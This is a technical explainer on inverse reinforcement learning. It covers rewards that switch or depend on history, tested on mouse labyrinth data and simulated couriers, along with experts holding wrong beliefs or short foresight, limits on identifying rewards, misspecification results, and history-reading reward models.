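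A single odd move has much less effect. If the expert had made five moves and only the third had gone left, the later guess would still give an 86 per cent probability that the expert was charging at that moment, so the learner would treat the move as a slip. The learner's first guesses at the rewards for the two intentions also have to differ. If they were the same, every move would count equally towards both intentions and the learner could never separate them.

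Zhu and colleagues compute rewards from action probabilities using the Boltzmann model, in which the odds of choosing one action over another depend on the difference between their Q-values. With α = 1, if the probability of moving right is 64% and of moving left is 36%, the Q-value of moving right is higher by ln(64/36), or about 0.58. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value gives the immediate reward. Zhu and colleagues solve the resulting linear equations directly instead of repeatedly guessing a reward and planning with it. Because the equations relate only actions in the same state, they leave one number per state undetermined, as potential shaping does.

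### What makes the intention change?

In the model Zhu and colleagues use, the next intention depends only on the current one. This suits an expert whose intentions change at random, but not a thirsty mouse, which usually stops looking for water because it has just drunk some.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the probability of a switch between rewards depend on the animal's location as well. They also let each reward depend on the last few locations, so reaching a water port can be worth more than staying there.

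They first tested this on a simulated 5-by-5 grid with a home and a water port. Under the water intention, the agent earned a reward for arriving at the port and another for leaving it, but nothing for staying. The agent usually switched to the home intention after drinking and to the water intention after returning home. The researchers generated 200 trajectories of 500 steps and compared models with and without each kind of dependence. Only the model with both kinds recovered the rewards accurately. It also tolerated moderate noise, with up to 30 per cent of the states and actions in the training data shuffled.

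The researchers then used recordings of ten thirsty mice moving freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 nodes, and a port at the end of one passage gave water at most once every 90 seconds. They fitted the model to 238 trajectories of 500 steps each and found three intentions, which they named water, home and explore. Under the explore intention, reaching the port from elsewhere was worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A mouse already at the port valued leaving at 1.0 and staying at 0.4, which makes sense because a mouse that has just drunk gets nothing by waiting a few more seconds.

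Models with a memory of three or four locations predicted the mice's behavior even better than the one with a memory of two, although they divided the trajectories in almost the same way. Longer memories require much more computation because the model treats each sequence of locations as a separate state. Two locations give 127² = 16,129 combinations and four give about 260 million, though most of them are routes a mouse can't take.

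Sheng and colleagues replace this list of past locations with a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary at each step. Their method, PRISM, gives the network an observation φ at each step, and the network estimates the probability f_k of each intention k. The learner combines this estimate with how well each intention explains the action:

P(intention k) ∝ f_k · π_k(a|s).

Suppose the network gives charging a probability of 70 per cent, and the expert then moves left. If the expert moves left 10 per cent of the time when charging and 90 per cent of the time when inspecting, the probability of charging falls to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 21 per cent. The maximisation step uses these probabilities to refit each reward and to train the network. The model treats the intentions at different steps as independent given the observations, so it needs no backward pass. The network's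 summary has to contain any memory of earlier events.

In a simulated test, an expert tried to reach one corner of a grid but might give up and head for the opposite corner. Each barrier it hit added one to a hidden frustration counter c, and it then switched goals with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9. The chance of switching rose from 15 per cent at the first barrier to 45 per cent at the third, by which point about two-thirds of experts would have switched. A model with a constant switching rate can't represent this increase.

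PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best, with the method of Zhu and colleagues close behind. The evidence that PRISM recovered the true rewards is weaker. Sheng and colleagues write that it had the smallest error in estimated values under both intentions, but their table shows this only for giving up. PRISM's error there was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for the method of Zhu and colleagues and 6.74 for a single fixed reward. For the original goal, the single reward had the smallest error, at 2.06 compared with 2.40 for PRISM.

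On the same mouse recordings, PRISM found the same three intentions as Ke and colleagues. It predicted held-out data better than their model, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73. If these are averages per move, PRISM typically assigned a probability of about 52 per cent to the mouse's actual move, and their model about 48 per cent.

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. It is useful that PRISM found these phases without labels, but they are weak evidence that the operators' goals changed, because someone whose only goal was to move the object would go through the same phases.

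### Rewards that change gradually

Thirst and tiredness may also shift an animal's priorities little by little. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, represent the reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few maps:

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ · uₖ(s).

Each map uₖ gives a fixed reward for every location, and its weight αₖ,ₜ changes over time. The weights follow a random walk, in which each new weight equals the previous one plus a small random change. With two maps, 127 nodes and 20 time steps, the learner has to estimate only 2 × (127 + 20) = 294 numbers, instead of the 2,540 needed to give every node a separate reward at every step.

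Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar trajectories from the thirsty mice and found one map with reward at the water port and another with reward at home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, and home became the more rewarding place after about six seconds. For a second group of mice, which weren't thirsty and had no water port, the method found an "explore" map with reward in many parts of the maze but not at home.

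All the trajectories share one set of weights, so the weights can describe individual mice only if the mice change their priorities at about the same time after entering the maze. If half of them turned for home after four seconds and half after eight, a gradual decline in the shared weight on water might describe the average well even though no mouse changed gradually. Ashwood and colleagues also needed over a hundred trajectories, because a single decision may reveal nothing about which map matters at that moment.

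Zhu and colleagues argue that step-like changes describe behaviour better, and their method predicted the behaviour of a simulated agent and the labyrinth mice more accurately than the gradual model did. However, the simulated agent switched abruptly, which favoured their method. Their method also predicted the simulated data better when each model had only one fixed reward, so some of its advantage on those data came from how it calculates rewards.

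A demonstrator may switch between objectives or change them as it learns, depending on the circumstances. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses one framework for both kinds of change. It found that mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives during each trial. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, it tracked rewards that changed as the animals learned.

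### An expert with the wrong model of the world

Suppose the short route to a charger passes lava, and the detour around it reduces the expert's reward by 0.25. If the expert thinks it will slip into the lava with probability q, and slipping in carries a penalty L, it takes the detour when qL is more than 0.25. With q = 0.2, any penalty above 1.25 explains the detour. If the true probability is 0.02 and the learner assumes the expert knows this, the learner has to infer a penalty above 12.5. The choice of route depends only on the product of q and L, so more recordings of the same choice can't separate the expert's belief from its preference.

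In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine study experts whose model of the dynamics is wrong. They treat actions that look poor in the real world as nearly optimal under the expert's own model, and estimate that model from tasks with a known reward. In the lava example, suppose the expert first does a task where slipping carries a known penalty of 1. If it accepts a penalty of up to 0.2 to avoid the risk, it must believe q is about 0.2. The learner can use this belief to infer the unknown penalty for lava. This works only if the expert has the same belief in both tasks and doesn't learn the true probability in between.

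Inverse rational control is a related method for agents that also see only part of the world. Ashwood and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kwon and colleagues, which inferred both an animal's subjective reward and the parameters that govern its changing beliefs in a POMDP. Unlike the methods of Choi and Kim, which reconstruct the expert's beliefs using the true model of the environment, inverse rational control treats the agent's model as unknown. It computes how a rational agent would update its beliefs and act under each candidate combination of model and reward, and searches for the combination that best explains the recorded actions.

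The humming charger shows why this is difficult, because the same recording fits two explanations. The expert starts out 70 per cent confident that the charger works, and thinks that a dead charger seems to hum 10 per cent of the time. It listens four times, hears nothing, and only then turns back. If it thinks a working charger hums audibly 40 per cent of the time, its confidence falls to 61, 51, 41 and finally 32 per cent, and giving up at that point seems reasonable. If it thinks the figure is 80 per cent, its confidence falls to 34 per cent after the first silence and to about 0.6 per cent after the fourth, so it would have to value this charger highly enough to keep listening with almost no hope.

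Changing the conditions can help distinguish the two experts. If an equally good charger opens next door, the expert with ordinary preferences who thinks the hum is faint will still be fairly hopeful after one silence that the first charger works. The expert who thinks the hum is reliable will already expect the first charger to be dead, and now has little reason to stay. The learner has to assume that the new charger changes the expert's alternatives but not its beliefs about the hum.

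Economists need similar assumptions. On the grid with 25 tiles and four moves, the policy leaves 25 numbers undetermined, which economists can supply by fixing the reward for one move on each tile. The policy then determines the other 75 rewards if the discount factor, the distribution of the private shocks and the expert's expectations are known. Letting the expert's believed slip probability vary by tile and move would add another 100 unknowns, so economists usually have to fix either the expectations or, as in the tennis study that Rawat and Rust cite, the goal.

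These assumptions affect predictions about new policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the world's highest. The tax had varied little, so past data could not directly show the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and calculated how they would respond to other tax levels. If some owners had been keeping their old cars because they expected the tax to fall, a model that assumed they expected no change would treat their waiting as a lack of interest in new cars. It could then underestimate how many would buy one after a cut.

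### An expert who looks only a few steps ahead

An expert can have the right beliefs and still plan only a few steps ahead. Suppose a weak charger worth 0.5 is two steps away and a strong one worth 1 is five steps away, with γ = 0.9. The strong charger is the better choice because its discounted value is 0.9⁴ = 0.66, against 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the weak one. An expert who looks only three steps ahead does not consider the strong charger and goes to the weak one. A learner that assumes unlimited foresight then infers that the weak charger is worth at least 0.73 times as much as the strong one, when the true ratio is 0.5.

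*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets planning depth vary with the situation. The method starts from adversarial IRL, which trains a reward function to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a policy's, while training the policy to maximise that reward. It trains several policies on one shared reward, each of which explicitly sums rewards over a different number of steps. A separate network, the router, then learns how much weight to give each policy in each state.

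They tested the method on recordings of 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The possible depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the pedestrian, and 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for the driver. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the participant's in episodes not used for training.

| Model | Pedestrian | Highway |
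|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct copying of actions | 68.9% | 79.4% |

A single limited depth gives most of the improvement over standard adversarial IRL on the pedestrian task. Letting the mixture vary with the state adds 3 percentage points on the pedestrian task and about 4 on the highway. Direct copying still predicts actions best, but it doesn't estimate a reward.

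The learned reward for the pedestrian was higher for stepping forward than for waiting in all ten combinations of road zone and distance to a car, but participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them. This fits someone who wants to cross but waits because of what might happen next. Standard adversarial IRL also learned a higher reward for stepping forward, so separating the desire to go from the decision to wait doesn't depend on variable depth.

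The inferred depth also doesn't strictly limit foresight, because each policy has a learned estimate of the value beyond its last explicit step. A two-step policy can therefore still account for the far side of the road. The researchers also fit the router directly to recorded actions, so its weights can improve predictions even if they don't measure how far a person looked ahead.

### Checking what no one can observe

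Simulations supply a known answer, but the simulated expert usually follows the model's own assumptions. For real animals and people, the commonest check is how well a model predicts behaviour that it wasn't trained on. Sheng and colleagues report these held-out log-likelihoods, where values closer to zero are better:

| Number of intentions | Labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
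| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The score improves with every added intention, so it can't determine the right number. Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions for the mice, partly because the gains were getting smaller. They chose four for the robot arm because further intentions corresponded to brief gripper adjustments that were hard to interpret.

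These scores may also be inflated because, as Sheng and colleagues describe it, the network's observation in the labyrinth and similar tasks includes the current action as well as the state. Suppose an expert flips a coin to go left or right, and the model has one intention that always goes left and another that always goes right. A network that receives the move as input can select the matching intention and give every move a probability near 1, even though the coin flip is unpredictable. Penalties on rapid switching between intentions limited this in the labyrinth, but the robot-arm experiment used none. Predicting each action from earlier observations only would be a fairer test.

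Researchers can also compare the inferred intentions with events. In the best model of Ke and colleagues, visits to the water port consistently came near the end of a water segment, although the model had no information about the port's location. Simpler versions produced water segments without any visit to the port. The best model's result supports interpreting its water segments as an intention to get water, but the model learned from movements that included those visits.

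Measurements from inside the animal provide a more independent check on inferred intentions. Ke and colleagues analysed 159 recordings of mice in an empty arena, taken from an earlier experiment in which Markowitz, one of their co-authors, and others had measured dopamine, a chemical messenger associated with reward. They used nine kinds of behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing, as the states, and their model inferred five intentions. The correlation between an intention's rewards and average dopamine changes was moderate for two intentions (0.40 and 0.48), weaker for two (0.18 and 0.27) and close to zero for one (0.04).

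Making rewards depend on earlier behaviour worsened the predictions in this dataset. Ke and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may not depend on such history. They also point out that they had merged repeated behaviours into single steps, so one step could last much longer than another, which could hide a real effect of history. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

Kim and colleagues compared participants' inferred planning depth with their questionnaire responses. More anxious participants varied their depth less on the pedestrian task, with a correlation of −0.30, but this weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task score. The strongest result after controlling for score was on the highway task, where more impulsive drivers increased their depth more when they were near the car ahead, with a correlation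 of 0.42. The corresponding correlation on the pedestrian task was −0.25 and not significant. The highway measure was also poorly reproducible, with a reliability of only 0.17 to 0.28 when the researchers retrained the model from different random starting points, so they averaged three training runs to reduce the noise.

Jha and colleagues also had their models generate long stretches of behaviour, which reproduced key features of the animals' performance. This is a harder test than predicting one action at a time, because small errors can build up. But a model with the wrong mix of preferences and beliefs could still pass it in a familiar environment, as both explanations of the silent charger would.

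An experiment that changes the hidden quantity can separate such explanations. Kim and colleagues propose putting people under time pressure, which should reduce the inferred planning depth. To test inferences about beliefs, an experimenter could tell half the participants that a working charger hums loudly and the other half that it hums faintly, while keeping the chargers and rewards the same. A sound method should then infer different beliefs but similar preferences in the two groups.

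## Can behaviour show whether the memory is in the goal or in the agent?

The courier at the junction alternated between depots A and B, and one bit of memory was enough to predict every turn. That bit could belong to the goal, but it could also belong to the surroundings or to the expert. At least four explanations fit the six recorded trips:

- Goal: a delivery earns a reward only if the previous parcel went to the other depot.
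- Signal: a light at the junction shows which depot is short of stock, and the expert follows it. The recording leaves out the light.
- Intention: the expert wants to supply one depot at a time, and switches to the other after each trip it makes.
- Habit: the expert turns the opposite way from its last turn, whatever the depots need.

Suppose each kind of expert carries out its choice 95 per cent of the time and the light changes after every trip. The recorded turns then have a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, under all four explanations. The explanations would still fit the data equally well after a thousand more trips without a mistake.

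The tie depends on how much freedom the learner gives each explanation. If the learner doesn't know how often intentions switch, and treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the five switches in the record have an average probability of 1/6. The goal explanation then leads by 6 to 1. That lead disappears if the learner is equally unsure which of many delivery rules is the goal, so it comes from the priors and not from the expert's behaviour. Economists would usually favour the hidden signal, as in the models that Rawat and Rust survey.

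A mistake can break the tie. Suppose the expert goes to A, then to B, and then to B again by mistake. The goal and habit explanations predict A for the fourth trip, but the light and intention explanations predict B, because the light and the intention have already switched to B. With a 5 per cent error rate, about 23 per cent of six-trip recordings contain a mistake followed by another trip.

### Three tests for the courier

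An experimenter doesn't have to wait for mistakes. Suppose the expert has just delivered to B, so that all four explanations predict A next.

In the carrying test, the experimenter carries the expert to A with a parcel, leaves the parcel there, and brings the expert back to the warehouse without letting the light change. Only the goal explanation predicts B, because the last parcel went to A but the expert has made no trip or turn of its own. In the light test, the experimenter holds the light at A for two trips. In the swap test, the experimenter switches the positions of the depots and tells the expert.

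| Explanation | Carrying test | Light test | Swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | B | A, then B | Turns right, to A |
| Signal | A | A, then A | Turns right, to A |
| Intention | A | A, then B | Turns right, to A |
| Habit | A | A, then B | Turns left, to B |

The carrying test distinguishes the goal from the other explanations, the light test distinguishes the signal, and the swap test distinguishes the habit. Without any one of these tests, the other two cannot distinguish between two of the explanations. Without the swap test, for example, they cannot distinguish a switching intention from a habit.

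The experimenter has to keep the light from changing during the carrying test. Otherwise the extra parcel would restock A, the light would change to B, and the goal and signal explanations would predict the same trip.

Small changes to the explanations can also undo these results. If the expert's intention switches whenever a parcel reaches the intended depot, the expert behaves exactly as the goal explanation predicts in all three tests. The two explanations still differ in foresight, because the usual models of switching intentions assume the expert plans as if its current intention will last. Suppose a slightly longer road to A passes a hut with a key that will save a lot of time on the next trip to B. An expert whose goal is to alternate collects the key, but one who currently wants only to supply A does not.

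A habit can also track deliveries instead of turns. The expert might take each parcel to the depot that didn't get the last one because it values doing so, or because it follows a routine without caring, and the three tests give the same results either way. The experimenter could charge the expert for every trip to B. If the expert then stops alternating, it is responding to the consequences, which an expert following a fixed routine would not do. If it carries on, it may be following a routine, or it may value alternation enough to accept the charge.

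### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

No experiment on behaviour can fully remove this last ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the learner is given the expert's full policy, which specifies what the expert would do in every state. They note that a state can include the whole history, so their argument covers goals with memory. They describe the expert as a reward R together with a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The learner must infer R from the policy π = p(R).

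The learner cannot rule out any reward, because every reward R fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. A robot also can't choose a policy that keeps its loss low under every reward. Whatever policy it follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward.

Preferring simple explanations is the usual remedy for this kind of problem, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails here. They describe three pairs that fit any policy π:

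- A planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A greedy planner, which picks the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which picks the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

For the courier, the planner that ignores its reward explains the alternating as pure habit. The greedy pair explains it as a goal, since its reward favours alternating. In the anti-greedy pair, the reward penalises alternating and the planner always chooses the action with the lowest reward.

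Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward produces π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. Each of the three pairs above needs only a few lines added to a program for π, so each is about as simple as a pair that fits can be. Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward in any pair that fits, and having the planner reverse it back, gives the same behaviour with a program of almost the same length.

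This proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give the true pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd pairs are close to the simplest, but they only conjecture that a sensible account of a human is more complex. They argue that such an account would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A sensible account of the courier is short, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between the pairs.

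A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this ambiguity with two physical theories that always make the same predictions. Data never change the theories' relative probability, but this doesn't matter because both predict equally well. The ambiguity does matter for rewards, because a robot that maximises alternation and one that minimises it will act differently.

### Assumptions that could settle the question

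Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable reward or planner, and that it can't learn these from observation alone. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

A weak assumption of this kind is that the expert takes the best action more often than any other. It rules out the courier that hates alternating and the one that alternates from habit with zero reward, since zero reward would make both turns equally likely. The remaining explanation is that the expert values alternating, so under this assumption every reliable habit counts as a preference.

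To allow for habits, the learner must also restrict the rewards it considers. Suppose it lets rewards depend on which depots get the parcels, but not on which way the courier turns. If the experimenter sometimes swaps the depots, a courier with a habit of alternating turns will sometimes go to A after a delivery to B and sometimes return to B, even when the depots are in the same places. The two cases differ only in the direction of its last turn. No reward for deliveries makes both choices strictly best, so the learner can recognise the habit. Under the same restriction, though, it would mistake a preference for a habit if a courier disliked turning the same way twice because of a sore shoulder.

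Looking inside the agent could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet at poker instead of folding. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These rewards are opposites in this hand but lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, someone reading the code could see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. A courier program might likewise store either its last depot or its last turn. The reader would still have to check that a variable called "last depot" records the last depot, and the variable alone wouldn't show whether the program values alternation.

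The learner can also train on behaviour with known rewards, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proposes. Its network learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of how people plan. The paper proves that with enough data the network's predictions become as accurate as the behaviour allows, if new demonstrators behave like those in the training data. Suppose alternating earned a reward of 1 for 30 per cent of the training couriers who did it, and nothing for the rest. If the two groups' recordings look alike, a network that minimises squared error will predict the average reward, 0.3, which is wrong for every courier.

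### Which wrong assumptions leave the reward usable?

Any practical model of an expert will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors matter when the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that, under its model of the expert, reproduces the expert's policy. They ask whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

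| Model the learner assumes | What is wrong with it | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Only the reliability α | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational | The expert follows another rule but takes the best actions most often | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only the weight on randomness | Yes | Yes |
| Perfectly optimal | Anything | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
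| Any of these | The discount factor or transition probabilities | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Suppose an expert picks the better of two depots 60 per cent of the time, whether the difference in reward is 1 or 10. A Boltzmann learner with α = 1 infers a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in both cases. A robot that maximises the inferred reward will always choose the better depot. But if it has to get one decision wrong to get another right, the inferred reward doesn't show which decision matters more.

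An incorrect discount factor can change a robot's choice. Suppose the expert is equally likely to choose a depot worth 1 or another that takes three steps longer to reach. With γ = 0.9, the farther depot must be worth 1/0.9³, or about 1.4. A learner that assumes γ = 0.5 infers a value of 8. If the robot then plans with this reward and the correct γ, the farther depot is worth almost six times as much as the nearer one, so the robot always goes there.

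Assuming the wrong memory can have a similar effect. A learner might give the courier a bit that tracks whether the number of trips is odd or even, when the goal depends on the last depot. The two bits change differently after a repeated delivery, so the learner has the wrong transition rule for the product MDP. The guarantees in the table no longer apply, even if the learner is right about how the expert chooses.

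These results require exactly the same optimal policies or ranking, so even a tiny error in γ counts as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards after removing differences in scale and potential shaping. It finds that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors, although Skalse and Abate had earlier expected the effects of tiny errors to be small.

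For example, suppose an expert should choose A 51 per cent of the time under the learner's model, but a slight bias reduces this to 49 per cent. The learner then infers a preference for B. Once the true and inferred rewards are put on the same scale, they are exact opposites, so the distance between them is the largest possible. This may not matter if the choice is trivial, but an unreliable expert can also produce a 51–49 split when the choice is important.

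Improving the model of behaviour is still worthwhile. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them.

In a 2017 post on learning human values, Steinhardt and Evans argue that hidden information and long-term plans, like human biases, can lead to misspecification and distort the values that a learner infers. If a courier spends a week clearing a blocked road to save time for the rest of the year, a learner with only that week's recordings may infer that the courier enjoys clearing roads. An AI system that pursued this inferred value would go on clearing roads that nobody needed. They add that machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe, but that this is weaker evidence that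 it has correctly inferred hidden variables such as preferences and beliefs.

According to an editor's note on the reposted version, having only short-term data would not be a problem if the learner knew the person's entire policy. The learner would then see, for example, that the courier clears roads only when this saves time later. The learner would still need an assumption about the planner.

### What other environments reveal

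If the learner knows how the expert plans, watching it in several environments can greatly narrow the set of possible rewards. Under maximum causal entropy with a known weight on randomness, here set to 1, every reward that fits a policy π has the form

R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)·V(s′),

where the learner can choose V(s) freely for each state. A second environment has its own transition probabilities, policy and values V₂, but the expression must give the same R. On a grid with 25 tiles and four moves, this produces 100 equations with 50 unknowns. If the transitions differ enough, the only remaining freedom is to add a constant to every reward, which is the result by Cao and colleagues mentioned earlier. If the two environments have the same transitions, the second adds nothing and all 25 values of V remain free.

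This calculation assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. A reward machine gives its rewards on transitions, which also depend on where the agent ends up, and some ambiguity then survives in every environment. Suppose the courier's machine discounts by 0.9 per trip. We can shape its rewards by giving a potential of 1 to the node that records a last delivery to A, and 0 to the other node:

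| Delivery | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A after B | 1 | 1.9 |
| B after A | 1 | 0 |
| A after A | 0 | −0.1 |
| B after B | 0 | 0 |

The shaped machine seems to describe an expert that wants to supply A and goes to B only so that the next delivery to A will earn more. Both machines lead to the same behaviour, even if the experimenter changes how likely each road is to lead to the wrong depot, because the node always follows the deliveries and so the potentials cancel. The difference between the machines doesn't matter for a robot that has to do the same job in a new town, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the expert cares about B.

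Telling the expert that a trip is the last could distinguish the two machines, because no later reward would cancel the potential. After a delivery to A, going to B on the last trip is better by 1 under the original machine but by only 0.1 under the shaped one. With α = 1, the expert would choose B 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 52 per cent in the second.

New environments can also reveal memory that made no difference before. For example, closing a depot distinguishes a bit that records the last depot from an odd–even bit. But new environments don't always help. In the block-stacking task with a forbidden arrangement, the two endings would still look the same if the blocks moved differently.

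### Learning from several imperfect experts

Different experts may share a goal but have different habits, which gives the learner another way to separate goals from habits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces a detailed model of the expert with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function that satisfies all these limits. To make the limits comparable, each reward function is non-negative and its values add up to 1 over the state–action pairs.

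For example, suppose one courier alternates between the depots while another takes every parcel to A, and the learner assumes that each falls short of the best possible return by at most 0.1. Returns are discounted averages with γ = 0.9, and the first parcel is due at A. If only alternation earns a reward, the A-only courier falls short by 0.45. If only deliveries to A earn a reward, the alternating courier falls short by 0.24. The learner rejects both rewards but keeps one that values all deliveries equally, so it can treat alternation as a habit. But if the A-only courier was doing the job badly, the limit of 0.1 was wrong and the learner may have rejected the true goal.

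Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set of possible rewards, as long as the existing limits stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is below p/n, where p is the share of its time spent on state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators never visited, and n is the number of pairs they did visit. If earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 10 per cent of its time on others, the condition requires a limit below 0.002. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their grid experiments used a much looser limit of 0.1.

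In those experiments, an agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, so none was close to optimal. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best return under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to reward whatever the demonstrators do most often.

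They also trained a language model on examples from five demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

The method still needs normative assumptions. Someone has to set the limits, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them when they are unknown. A reward that values every action equally always survives, so the learner needs a baseline policy that it assumes is clearly worse, such as a courier who never leaves the warehouse. It picks the surviving reward under which the demonstrators outperform this baseline by the most. The theory covers only Markov rewards in one fixed environment. To apply it to the courier, someone must first supply the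 memory bit, and a wrong bit could make a competent courier appear to exceed its limit.

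## Can a reward model that reads the whole history replace an explicit task automaton?

Someone who doesn't know which memory the courier needs can leave the choice to a recurrent neural network, the kind that PRISM uses to track intentions. The network's memory is a list of numbers, h. At each step it updates h and uses the new value, h′, to produce a reward:

h′ = δ(h, s, a), reward = R(s, a, h′).

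A reward machine also has a δ and an R, but someone usually has to supply its labels and limit its number of nodes. In the network, training sets both δ and R, so one of the numbers in h might come to encode the last depot without anyone suggesting that the depot matters. The SAT-based methods that learn their own labels also remove part of this work, but they need a small, finite set of states.

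A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can do the same job without a running memory by comparing each step with all the earlier ones. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Preference Transformer, from 2023, as an example.

Reward models for language models already read a history in this sense. They score a response together with its prompt, so "yes" can score high after one question and low after another. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also gives its transformer a set of earlier choices by one type of person, which the transformer uses to predict that type's next choice.

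### Ratings, comparisons and demonstrations

The most direct way to train such a network is with ratings of whole trajectories. If Gᵢ is the rating of trajectory i and rᵢₜ is the reward that the network gives its step t, training minimises the squared error

Σᵢ (Gᵢ − Σₜ rᵢₜ)².

Suppose a supervisor scores every possible pair of deliveries, giving one point for each parcel that goes to the right depot. The first parcel should go to A, and the second to whichever depot didn't get the first.

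| Deliveries | Rating | Best fit without memory |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 1 |
| A, then A | 1 | 1.5 |
| B, then A | 1 | 1 |
| B, then B | 0 | 0.5 |

The best-fitting model without memory assigns 0.75 to each delivery to A and 0.25 to each delivery to B, so it ranks two deliveries to A above the correct sequence. A model with one bit of memory fits all four ratings exactly. Unlike the courier's demonstrations, these ratings are therefore direct evidence that the reward needs memory.

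People often find it easier to compare two trajectories than to rate one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes the usual training method, which follows the Bradley–Terry model. If R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, the model assumes that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

exp(R(τ₁)) / (exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the person's actual choice. With the ratings above as total rewards, the supervisor would prefer "A, then B" to "B, then A" 73 per cent of the time. An undiscounted reward without memory gives both the same total and predicts 50 per cent. Comparisons reveal less than ratings because they depend only on differences, so adding 5 to every total changes nothing.

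A demonstration comes with neither a rating nor an alternative. Maximum entropy IRL supplies the alternatives by comparing the demonstration with every trajectory the robot could have produced, which is impractical when there are trillions of them. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, compare it only with trajectories the robot has produced during training. Their method, LEOPARD, gives each demonstration τ the probability

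exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + Σₖ exp(βR(τₖ))),

where β expresses the teacher's reliability and the sum covers the robot's own trajectories and any demonstrations that the teacher ranked lower. Failed demonstrations work the other way round, with the robot's trajectories ranked above them. Comparisons fit the same formula, with a single trajectory in the sum.

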